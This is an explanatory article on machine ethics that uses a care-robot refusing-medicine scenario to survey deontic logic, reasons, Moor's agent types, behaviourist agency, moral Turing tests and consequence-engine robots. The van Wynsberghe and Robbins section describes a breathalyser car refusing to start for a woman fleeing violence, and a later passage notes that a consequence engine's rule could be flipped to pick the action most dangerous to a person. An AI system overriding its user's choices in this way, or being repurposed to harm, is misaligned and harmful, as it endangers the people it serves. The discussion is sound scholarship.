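# Machine ethics: designing robots that must decide which actions are permissible or obligatory

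## What does it mean for a robot to decide what is permissible or obligatory?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. It draws on moral philosophy and computer science, and it became a research field in the 2000s, as engineers began to plan robots for homes and hospitals. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, defended the new field partly by arguing that what machines do now and will do in the future has ethical ramifications. They pointed to South Korea, which had enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010, a goal it did not meet.

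Machine ethics is about which of the available actions a machine should take when nobody is controlling it. It differs from the ethics of how people use and treat robots, which covers questions such as whether an army should send armed drones over a town or whether it is wrong to kick a robot dog. Some writers use "robot ethics" for both.

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) wrote a scenario about an ordinary case for a survey in *Ethics 4.0*. Lena, a nursing robot, looks after Mrs M. at home. Mrs M. is physically ill but has a clear mind. One day she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains what the medicine does for her health, and then either accepts the refusal or insists that she take it.

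Until recently, roboticists had little to offer on such a choice. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on robot safety as dealing mostly with avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. But Lena can either offer the tablet or withdraw it without bumping into anyone, so avoiding collisions doesn't settle which the robot should do. Lena could also crush the tablet into Mrs M.'s yoghurt without a collision, and that would be a serious wrong. According to TM Magazine, a publication for healthcare professionals, NICE, which issues guidance on health and social care in England, has a rule that care home staff should not give residents medicine without their knowledge if they have the capacity to decide about their treatment.

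Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind want robots to respect a wider set of common-sense constraints, which they call semantic safety. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. These constraints are closer to Lena's problem but don't cover it, because both examples concern harm, and a robot that cared only about preventing harm would have some reason to insist on the medicine.

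Human carers already have rules for this situation. Under the international code that Soares and colleagues summarise, nurses should respect a patient's refusal, but should also give the information needed for a good decision and consider whether some impairment is distorting that decision. NICE recommends that care home staff record why a resident refused, if the resident will say, and tell the prescriber about any continuing refusal if the resident agrees. Lena therefore has more to decide than whether the robot should accept a refusal or insist, because the robot could do several things that differ in moral status.

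### Forbidden, permissible, obligatory

An action is forbidden if it is wrong to do, permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if it is wrong not to do. Any one of these terms can define the others, as long as refraining from an action counts as something an agent can do. If we start with "obligatory", an action is forbidden when refraining from it is obligatory, and permissible when refraining from it is not obligatory. If we start with "permissible", an action is obligatory when refraining from it is not permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme to William of Ockham in the Middle Ages and to Leibniz.

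"Permissible" has a slightly wider sense here than in everyday speech because it includes whatever is obligatory. Actions that are neither obligatory nor forbidden are optional. In Lena's case, it is plausible that offering the tablet at the prescribed hour is obligatory, hiding it in food is forbidden, and mentioning its benefits a second time is optional. The traditional scheme puts every action in exactly one of these three classes, but that works only if obligations never conflict. A robot with one rule to give every prescribed dose and another never to medicate a person who refuses will have conflicting obligations the first time Mrs M. says no. Researchers in deontic logic, the formal study of these terms, have worked on this problem.

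Designers with a background in collision avoidance are most likely to overlook obligations. A machine whose only rules prohibit movements can always comply by standing still, but standing still can be wrong once some actions are obligatory.

### Reasons

On the usual philosophical account, reasons determine whether an action is permissible or obligatory. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not the agent is aware of it. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is her motivating reason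 but does not justify the tax.

A person can also have a reason that does not motivate them. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone about to jump into a canal has not noticed that it is frozen. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate a person who does not know about it.

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* (2021), Tsung-Hsing Ho describes a drowning girl whose father, a good swimmer, is close by. For Ho, the father's ability to swim well is a normative reason that requires him to save her. He will probably jump in without thinking of this fact, but it still justifies what he does. (Ho's argument would also hold if the reason were instead the girl's danger, and the father's ability only made the rescue possible.) Ho calls a robot that sees the girl and does nothing "morally faulty" because it fails to do what the reasons require, not because of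 any inability to deliberate about them.

We can talk about reasons for a robot's actions even if it has no mind. Someone has to decide which actions are permissible or obligatory for the robot, based on facts about moral norms and likely benefits and harms. Those facts are normative reasons, and they hold regardless of what happens inside the machine.

Ho's robot sees the girl, but a robot whose camera points the other way is a harder case. Philosophers disagree about whether facts that an agent cannot know affect what it ought to do. In an example by Judith Thomson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a freak coincidence means that flipping your light switch will badly burn your neighbour. Thomson accepts that you ought not to flip it. Many others find that hard to believe, and some of them hold that only facts an agent can know bear on what it ought to do. Another response,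 which suits engineering well, is to keep both verdicts and use them for different purposes. Suppose a robot serves peanut sauce to a patient whose allergy nobody has recorded. Relative to all the facts, it ought not to have served the sauce, and this verdict helps its designers work out what it needs to check before serving food. But serving the sauce was permissible relative to the information the robot had, and an inspector should use that verdict to assess whether its decision procedure is sound.

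Few reasons settle a matter alone. A pro tanto reason has some weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a joke's humor is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and the embarrassment it will cause someone is a pro tanto reason not to. If the embarrassment weighs more, one ought not to tell the joke; if neither reason outweighs the other, one may tell it or not. Lena likewise has to weigh the benefit of the medicine against Mrs M.'s refusal. A reason that is outweighed still counts. After Lena has put the tablet away, Mrs M.'s health is still a reason to offer it again later, or to ask whether the prescriber might be told. Weight is a metaphor, and philosophers dispute how far it goes. Some argue that reasons do not simply add up, and that the same fact can count for more in one context than in another. Anyone who designs a program to score each consideration and sum the scores is assuming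 that reasons do add up.

Reasons also differ in whom they apply to. Ho imagines James, a seven-year-old whose obesity endangers his health, and asks whether his mother, Mary, or his doctor, David, could force him to lose weight. James's welfare is a reason to force him, and his autonomy is a reason not to. Both are agent-neutral reasons, which apply to anyone. Mary has a further reason, that she is his mother. This reason is agent-relative because it applies to her and not to David, and it might permit her to force James to lose weight even if David may not.

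Agent-relative reasons can change obligations too. If a stranger who swims well is standing beside the drowning girl's father, both have reason to rescue her, but the father's reason is stronger. Ho then supposes that both men are doctors on their way to patients, and that the father says he can easily rescue her alone. In that case the stranger may be free to walk on, but the father is not.

A rough test for whether a reason is agent-relative, which goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is whether a general statement of the reason has to refer to the person who has it. The encyclopedia's entry *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative* applies the test to phoning a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, calling a stranger would do as well, and the reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that the person is the caller's own friend, the reason is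 agent-relative. Philosophers have drawn the line in other ways, partly because some of them doubt that reasons have a general form, but the test works for the cases robot designers face. For instance, being assigned to Mrs M. would give the robot Lena a reason to check on her, but Lena's assignment would give no such reason to the robot that delivers Mrs M.'s groceries.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

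Machines differ in how far considerations like these are part of how they work. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), proposed a classification that much of the field has adopted.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders, even if nothing in their design concerns children.

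An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor mentions cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. A robot example, adapted from Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik's *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (2018), is a floor cleaner whose makers can prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs.

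Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's model is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A modest real example is a Nao, a small humanoid robot that Michael and Susan Anderson programmed to remind patients to take their medicine. The news site AZoRobotics reports that when a patient refuses, the robot weighs the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy, and backs off if the risk is low, as with a painkiller.

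A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Robots of this kind exist only in fiction, such as the film *I, Robot*, which features a self-conscious robot that Ho considers a person.

Machine ethics is mainly about explicit agents. Moor thought that aiming for full agents was too ambitious, at least for the time being, and that stopping at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". For example, a self-driving car could sometimes greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that a car without some explicit ethical agency can hardly meet the expectation that it will do so. Machine ethics also covers implicit agents, because an engineer who removes an action from a robot's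 options has decided that the action is forbidden. Impact agents matter mainly as a reminder that many machines have moral effects that nobody designed.

The border between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than Moor's examples suggest. Moor classifies machines by how they reason, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that the reasoning of complex systems is often too opaque for a regulator to inspect. They would instead call a machine an explicit ethical agent if the theory that best predicts its behaviour identifies some actions as ethical, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those. A floor cleaner that comes with a proof of good behaviour is therefore implicit, and if it pushes a toddler down the stairs, it is defective in the same way as a toaster that electrocutes its owner. A cleaner that generally avoids such accidents by assessing the consequences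 of its actions is explicit, and when it fails, one can ask whether it chose wrongly. Oddly, this means that a robot can stop being an explicit agent by becoming perfectly reliable. The definition would probably also make the Andersons' Nao an implicit agent, because its task is so narrow that its choices ought to be predictable. Moor's criterion fits better with what designers do, because they know what they have put into the program even when a regulator does not.

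A robot's skill at such decisions would not show that it should make them. Moor notes that a robot might be competent to choose a person's next meal, but the person could still reasonably prefer to choose it. The critical care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026) accept robots only under supervision, and one says that at this point a robot "should not administer medication at all".

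Moor and Ho still differ over what a moral robot needs. Moor wants robots that act from ethical principles and do not merely conform to them, while Ho's drowning case requires only conformity. A swimming-pool robot that dives for any body that sinks and stays down would do everything Ho asks of it, though nothing in its program represents a life or a duty to save one. One can therefore ask which reasons should shape a robot's design without asking whether the robot must grasp them. Designers cannot avoid the first question, whatever they are building. The second is open to dispute, and behaviourists about moral agency, who hold that only actions count and not inner life, answer that the robot need not grasp the reasons.

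The dispute has practical consequences. An engineer may understand why Mrs M.'s refusal matters and still build a Lena that withdraws the tablet whenever it hears "no". On most days that robot does what there is reason to do. Then Mrs M. runs a high fever and says no to everything, including water. The robot still withdraws the tablet, although her refusal no longer expresses the choice of a person with a clear mind, which is what made it a reason to put the tablet away.

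## What is the behaviourist view of moral agency, and why do robot designers use it?

On the behaviourist view, an entity is a moral agent if people can assess its actions as right or wrong and those actions can conform to moral norms, whatever its inner life. Lena can therefore be a moral agent whether it understands what a refusal is or only withdraws the tablet whenever it hears "no". When the word-matching Lena lets a feverish Mrs M. go without her medicine, we can say that it acted wrongly without asking what, if anything, it was thinking.

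What Ho calls psychological conceptions of moral agency are more demanding. They may require an agent to respond to moral reasons rationally, or even emotionally, and to be able to justify its judgements. Ho concedes that these conceptions may be closer to what philosophers and laypeople have in mind, but sets them aside because a robot can work unsupervised as long as its behaviour has acceptable effects. Ho uses a minimal definition, under which an action counts as a moral action as long as it causes effects that someone could evaluate as morally right or wrong. The robots Ho has in mind lack emotions, consciousness and any sense of self.

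The behaviourist view suits engineers because they can test behaviour. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has feelings, but engineers can check a log to see whether it withdrew the tablet. A designer can specify how a robot should behave, test it against that specification and show the results to an inspector.

### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, gave the most detailed account of what they call "mind-less morality". They start from the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends on what one observes about it. A level of abstraction is a chosen set of observables, each with a defined range of possible values. They imagine a collector, a hobby mechanic and an economist discussing what is probably a car. The collector notes its anti-theft device and single previous owner, the mechanic its replacement engine,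 and the economist its market value. All three may be right, but they are using different levels of abstraction, and people who disagree should first check that they are using the same level.

At a given level, the values of the observables at any moment make up the thing's state. To be an agent, it has to meet three conditions:

- Interactivity: the thing and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
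- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

"Autonomy" means much less here than in ordinary moral talk, and implies nothing about free choice.

Their example of a learning machine is Menace, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made, and after a draw or a win adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games, Menace stops losing. Someone who watches one game cannot tell that Menace learns, so at that level it is not adaptive and not an agent. Someone who watches a tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the instructions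 sees Menace only following a fixed procedure for updating its boxes, so at that level it is no longer adaptive and not an agent.

### A threshold for a hospital robot

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They judge its behaviour with a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables and returns a single value. People agree on a tolerance in advance. The agent is morally good if the function's value never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if some action raises it above the tolerance.

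One of their examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being and has to keep it close enough to a desired level. They give no figures, so suppose that a robot looks after the heating, blankets and hot drinks for three patients. Each patient rates their comfort from 0 to 10, and the staff want everyone at 8. If the ratings are a, b and c, the threshold function could be the distance between the actual and desired ratings:

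T = √((8 − a)² + (8 − b)² + (8 − c)²)

The staff set the tolerance at 3. On an evening when the ratings are 7, 8 and 6, T is √5, about 2.2, and the robot is doing well. If all three ratings are 6, T is √12, about 3.5, and the robot has failed. If the ratings are 8, 8 and 5, T is exactly 3, which is just acceptable.

A nurse who cares most about the worst-off patient might reverse those last two verdicts by replacing T with the largest shortfall of any one patient and setting the tolerance at 2. Three patients at 6 would then be acceptable, but one patient at 5 would not. The mathematics doesn't favour either function. Floridi and Sanders say that humans have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement, and the same must be true of the function.

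The choice of observables matters just as much. So far, the robot could get a perfect score by wrapping a blanket around a patient who has told it to go away. The staff could add an observable r, the number of refusals the robot has overridden that day, and use T + 10r as the threshold function, keeping the tolerance at 3. One overridden refusal then puts the robot over the tolerance however comfortable everyone is, so overriding a refusal is in effect forbidden. This version would still go wrong with Mrs M.'s fever, because it counts every refusal the same way. The staff would need another observable for whether the patient is able to decide.

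Calling an agent evil after a single breach is harsh for a machine that makes thousands of small decisions. For an email filter that learns its user's preferences, Floridi and Sanders prefer a function that measures the percentage of messages it filters wrongly. A hospital might accept a robot that serves lukewarm tea a certain percentage of the time, but it would probably not accept one that sometimes overrides patients' refusals.

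### Being the source of an action and being responsible for it

Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a security camera. Both record information about a patient, make decisions without prompting, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but the footage doesn't show which. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

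One could object that two things can look the same on film and still differ, as a sugar pill and a painkiller do. Floridi and Sanders would ask which observable missing from the film makes the moral difference. They consider goals, intentions and freedom, but the only objection they find strong is that a machine cannot be responsible for what it does.

They agree that blaming a machine would be ridiculous. In their terms, an agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, but to the dogs the search is a game, so they are a source of good without being responsible for it. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, so he was the source of that evil but not responsible for it. When a machine is the source of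 an evil, the suitable response is to repair, disconnect or delete it, but this is not a punishment.

"Accountable" is an odd word for a machine, because it normally describes someone who can be asked to explain themselves. Using it could also draw attention away from the people who made the machine. According to Fabio Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* (2019), the philosopher Deborah Johnson holds that machines can be moral entities but never moral agents, because humans set the ends they serve. Floridi and Sanders point out that large teams write software, often using other people's components, so it isn't always possible to find a particular person to hold accountable. But that is at least as good a reason to hold the manufacturer accountable, and Floridi and Sanders themselves count organisations as agents.

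Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), distinguish the user's view of a machine from the designer's. They argue that if a table that cannot change controls the machine, the designer's view shows that the machine is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This is a problem for a theory meant to help designers, who are most likely to see the code. A care robot whose software the maker freezes before delivery would probably fail the adaptability condition even from the user's view. However, a designer can use a threshold function whether or not the robot counts as an agent. The staff in the comfort example need to know whether T + 10r has gone over 3, and they can also find that out for a robot whose software is frozen.

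### The moral Turing test

Another way to define good behaviour is by comparison with people. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a human judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral performance from a human's. In the simplest form, the judges converse only about morality and must identify the machine no more often than chance for it to pass. The test is attractive partly because the judges do not have to agree on an ethical theory first.

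Because conversation is a poor guide to conduct, Allen and colleagues also considered giving the judges pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people would fail this test, because the judges would recognise it. They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which the judges say whether one agent is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if they do not choose it. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test still does not examine the performance of morally significant actions, while Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends it.

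*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) treats the test as a special case of "behavioral alignment", which a machine has if it behaves indistinguishably from a human. Moral behaviour is only part of human behaviour, so a machine could pass the moral test and still be easy to recognise as a machine from the rest of its behaviour.

Ho applies the test to one area of life at a time. A self-driving car is a moral agent in the driving dimension if its driving is externally indistinguishable from that of a morally good human driver. It might slow down near a school, give cyclists room and stop after a collision. Passing would not show whether the same software could handle someone refusing a tablet, and Ho reserves the term "whole moral agent" for a robot that does as well as a morally good human in every aspect of daily life. A manufacturer can therefore test a car's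 driving without first settling the rest of ethics, but someone still has to decide which drivers are morally good. If the carers in a comparison group sometimes hid tablets in food, a robot could do the same and be hard to tell apart from them.

### Is the view really behaviourist?

Ho cites Floridi and Sanders as behaviourists, but the label fits them only in part. A strict behaviourist describes a thing by how it responds to what happens to it. Floridi and Sanders also require states that change without a stimulus, and rules that change with experience. Though these sound like facts about the machine's insides, a "state" in their sense is only the set of values that the observables have at the chosen level, and a spectator at Menace's tournament can see that it adapts without opening a matchbox. They are therefore behaviourists about what counts as evidence, but their conditions rule out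 a machine that always gives the same fixed response to each input.

They are not functionalists, either. Functionalists define an inner state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. For them, pain is roughly whatever state injury causes that makes a creature wince and try to protect the injured part. A machine could have that state, because it does not matter what the state is made of.

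Unlike the word-matching Lena, a second version of the robot could have one inner state that tracks whether Mrs M. has refused and another that tracks whether her mind is clear, and withdraw the tablet only when both conditions hold. Before the fever, the two robots behave identically, so the records of those days give no basis for preferring either. A behaviourist can find the difference by testing how each robot would act if Mrs M. were feverish, but has to think of that test. A functionalist can find it on the first day by examining the program. Floridi and Sanders require only that a machine's states and rules can change in certain ways, not that any state play the role of registering a refusal. Moor's explicit ethical agents, which process ethical information, come closer to a functionalist standard. Whether playing such a role would amount to understanding is a separate question.

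### Reasons without a mind

Designers who ignore a robot's mind can still appeal to normative reasons, which do not depend on it. Ho calls a reason available to a robot if it is there to justify what the robot does, even if the robot could never offer it as a justification. (Ho denies that all the reasons available to humans are available to robots as well.)

In the comfort example, the reasons explain the design. The patients' ratings are among the observables because comfort is a benefit, and the staff multiply r by 10 because there is a norm against treating people against their will. The program contains only the number. If an inspector asked why it is 10 and not 1, the staff could point out that with 1, a robot whose patients were perfectly comfortable could override three refusals a day and stay within its tolerance. To explain why that is unacceptable, they would have to talk about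 patients and what their refusals mean, and facts about the robot's inner life would not help.

### Earthquakes and bacteria

If causing bad effects is enough for moral action, an avalanche that buries a village seems to be a moral agent. Ho gives two replies to this worry. The first is that it is a problem for behaviourism, which Ho examines because it is popular in robot ethics, without claiming that it is correct. The second is that Ho's argument concerns only agents that can perform as morally as humans do, which natural events cannot. These replies defend Ho's argument but do not solve the problem with the behaviourist definition. It might help to stress that a moral agent's actions must be able to conform to norms, since an avalanche that stops short of the village has not complied with a norm. But a behaviourist would then have to appeal to more than effects to explain why a robot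 that stops short of a pedestrian has complied with one.

Floridi and Sanders consider a level of abstraction at which an agent is anything that affects its environment. They accept that this level does not distinguish a person from an earthquake, and conclude that it leaves out too much. They therefore add interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An earthquake is not adaptable because it does not learn from experience.

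Bacteria on a hospital ward are harder to exclude. A population of bacteria acts on patients and reacts to drugs, multiplies without prompting, and evolves resistance, which changes how it reacts to the same drugs. It can also kill people. Floridi and Sanders cannot object that a population is not an individual, because they allow organisations to be agents. They could accept that the bacteria are moral agents, since they already count some animals as moral agents and describe the larger class of moral agents as the "cost" of their approach.

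A behaviourist definition of moral agency that also covers bacteria can still be a good guide to building robots, so its breadth matters little to engineers. The definition becomes a problem if people infer from the words "moral agent" that a machine cares about them or deserves their trust.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) worry about that inference, among other things, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They review the usual reasons for building machines capable of moral reasoning and conclude that none is adequate.

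Some machine ethicists say that robots that make moral decisions are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but Corti passes its findings to a human operator, who makes the decisions. Similarly, people don't expect a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics.

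Van Wynsberghe and Robbins disagree with those who say that robots need ethics so that they don't hurt people. If harm is the concern, they say, the goal is a safe robot, and calling it "moral" invites users to believe that it cares for them. We already make lawnmowers safe with guards and lift doors safe with sensors, and we keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that people can restrict where a complex robot works if its engineers cannot foresee how it will behave. The unpredictable moves of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, are harmless because they stay on the board. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because moral machines would earn public trust.

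Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest that a moral robot that refuses to let people misuse it could put someone in danger. They describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser will not let it start. They also doubt that machines would be better moral reasoners than people, because judging this would require a standard of moral truth, and moral dilemmas, unlike chess games, do not end in a clear win or loss. Even if machines did reason better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that programming ethical theories would teach us much about human morality, since people's actual moral judgements depend heavily on emotion and circumstance. They want a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

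In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), one contributor argues that van Wynsberghe and Robbins conceive of artificial moral agents too narrowly, as machines on the way to becoming full moral agents like us. The contributor proposes that, for engineering purposes, moral reasoning can be just the ability to select between alternatives under constraints that people generally regard as moral. The contributor admits that this definition covers thermostats as well as humans, but thinks it is useful for building artificial agents.

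But if this reply allows a thermostat to be a moral agent, van Wynsberghe and Robbins can say that they were right to ask for plainer words. The remaining dispute is whether safety covers everything a robot has to get right, and their own examples suggest that it does not. They ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine, to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. But the robot will either bring the wine or not, so its designers have to choose a policy even if they never use the word "moral". Safety alone would favour refusing the wine, and it would not rule out crushing Mrs M.'s tablet into her yoghurt. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics cannot be reduced to safety.

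They could answer that such decisions should go to a person, as they do with Corti. That would work in a hospital with staff on every ward, but it is less useful to someone alone at home at night, unless robots stay out of such homes or can call somebody. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan weigh the arguments on both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly.

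The moratorium also needs more support than the rest of the argument gives it, because weak reasons for building something do not show that selling it does harm. The most concrete harm that van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe is that the word "moral" misleads users, and a rule about advertising could address that. A manufacturer that followed the rule could sell Lena as a medication reminder, but would still have to decide what the robot does when Mrs M. says no.

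## How can a robot weigh harms and benefits?

To decide what Lena does when Mrs M. says no, a designer can have the robot predict the outcome of each action and choose the least harmful one. Or the designer can ask ethicists what the robot should do in a range of cases and have a program derive a general principle from their answers. Researchers have built robots that use each method, including the Andersons' Nao, which reminds people to take their medication.

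### Predicting what each action will do

Consequences are a natural starting point for roboticists because a robot can estimate them. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* points out that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings. Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each action it could take and scores the danger to itself and to the person, giving 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

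| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this example, the person is heading for a hole, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into them before they reach it. A robot that only avoided collisions would let them fall in.

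Winfield and colleagues tested the idea on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and could not detect the hole, which existed only in software. Every half-second, A simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. H had ordinary collision avoidance, so A could make it turn aside just by getting in its way. In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, A kept H out of the hole in every run.

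The third trial added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved one in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that A had time to save one, but sometimes "dithers". It would set off towards one robot, detect that the other was in danger too, turn, and reach neither. Its successes depended a lot on chance, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes let A detect one robot's danger first.

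The team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but thought that such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Leaving it out was reasonable in an experiment, but in a product it would amount to a bad policy. If A had tossed a coin and stuck to the result, it could probably have saved at least one of them in most of those 14 runs, without favouring either robot.

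### When the prediction is wrong

A's simulator assumes that H will continue in a straight line at its current speed. H never does so exactly, but the simulation restarts every half-second from H's latest position, so the error shrinks as A gets closer. Restarting also helps to explain the dithering, because A keeps no record of which robot it was trying to save.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to two Nao robots, which the Andersons also use. The ethical Nao overrides its current course only if the best option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This threshold stops it from switching back and forth over trivial differences. The threshold would not settle a dilemma between two equally urgent rescues, because their scores would never differ by 0.2, and the robot might then carry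 on towards its original goal.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) contrasts the e-puck, which evaluates every action on a grid, with the Nao, which samples at most five destinations: two fixed locations and three points along the other robot's predicted path. Sampling saves time, but if the only safe destination is not in the sample, the Nao will miss it, however good its predictions are.

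Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove that a consequence engine makes the right choices. They rebuilt the e-puck experiment as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans, who each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to confirm that the robot always saved a human if it believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. They separately proved that the engine picks an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every alternative.

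Even so, one of the two humans never fell in, and the other fell in 71.8% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, where the hole lay between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. A detail of route planning that nobody meant as a moral choice therefore determined which human the robot could save.

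The proofs cover how the engine chooses given its predictions, but not the predictions themselves, which are only as accurate as the simulator. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad moves later.

### What the danger scores leave out

Under Winfield and colleagues' if-then rule, only the order of the scores matters. If a collision counted as 1 and a fall as 100, the robot would still move ahead and to the right. The sizes matter once the robot is unsure what will happen. Suppose it estimates that the person has a probability *p* of falling in if it stands still, and that a collision is certain if it intervenes. With a fall scored as 10 and a collision as 4, the expected danger to the person is 10*p* for standing still and 4 for intervening, so the robot should intervene if *p* is above 0.4. If the designers had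 scored a collision as 2, it should intervene if *p* is above 0.2. Winfield and colleagues offered 4 as an example of an intermediate value, and their experiments did not depend on it. In a robot that handles probabilities, that number would help determine how likely a fall must be before the robot collides with someone to prevent it.

Whoever sets the numbers therefore has a good deal of power. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) raises the question of whether people who can build an ethical robot can also build an unethical one. They might do so by changing a consequence engine's rule to pick the action most dangerous to the person, which the same simulator would find.

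The scores also leave out what the person wants. The e-puck's model of H contains a position, a heading and a speed. If H stood for a climber who meant to go down the hole on a rope, A would still block the way. The later Nao gives some weight to people's wishes, because it obeys spoken orders to go to one of the two locations, even a dangerous one. But it interrupts an order if the other robot is heading for danger, and resumes once that robot has stopped. A Lena built this way would treat Mrs M.'s refusal as an order it could override to protect her health.

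### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Adding up pleasure and displeasure is no better at handling a refusal. In 2007, Anderson and Anderson described how a utilitarian machine would calculate the total. For each person an action affects, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale such as −2 to 2, by its duration and probability. It then adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

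Suppose that reporting Mrs M.'s refusal to a nurse has a 50% chance of leading her to take the medicine, which would make her slightly more comfortable (1) for two days. This benefit scores 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. The report is also certain to annoy her (−1) for half a day, which scores −0.5. The total is 0.5, so reporting scores higher than doing nothing. But hiding the tablet in her yoghurt scores 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, provided she never finds out, because the calculation counts her autonomy only through her annoyance.

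The Andersons turned instead to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which bind an agent unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons proposed getting the verdicts from ethicists and having a computer find the procedure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested this in a system called MedEthEx, on a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

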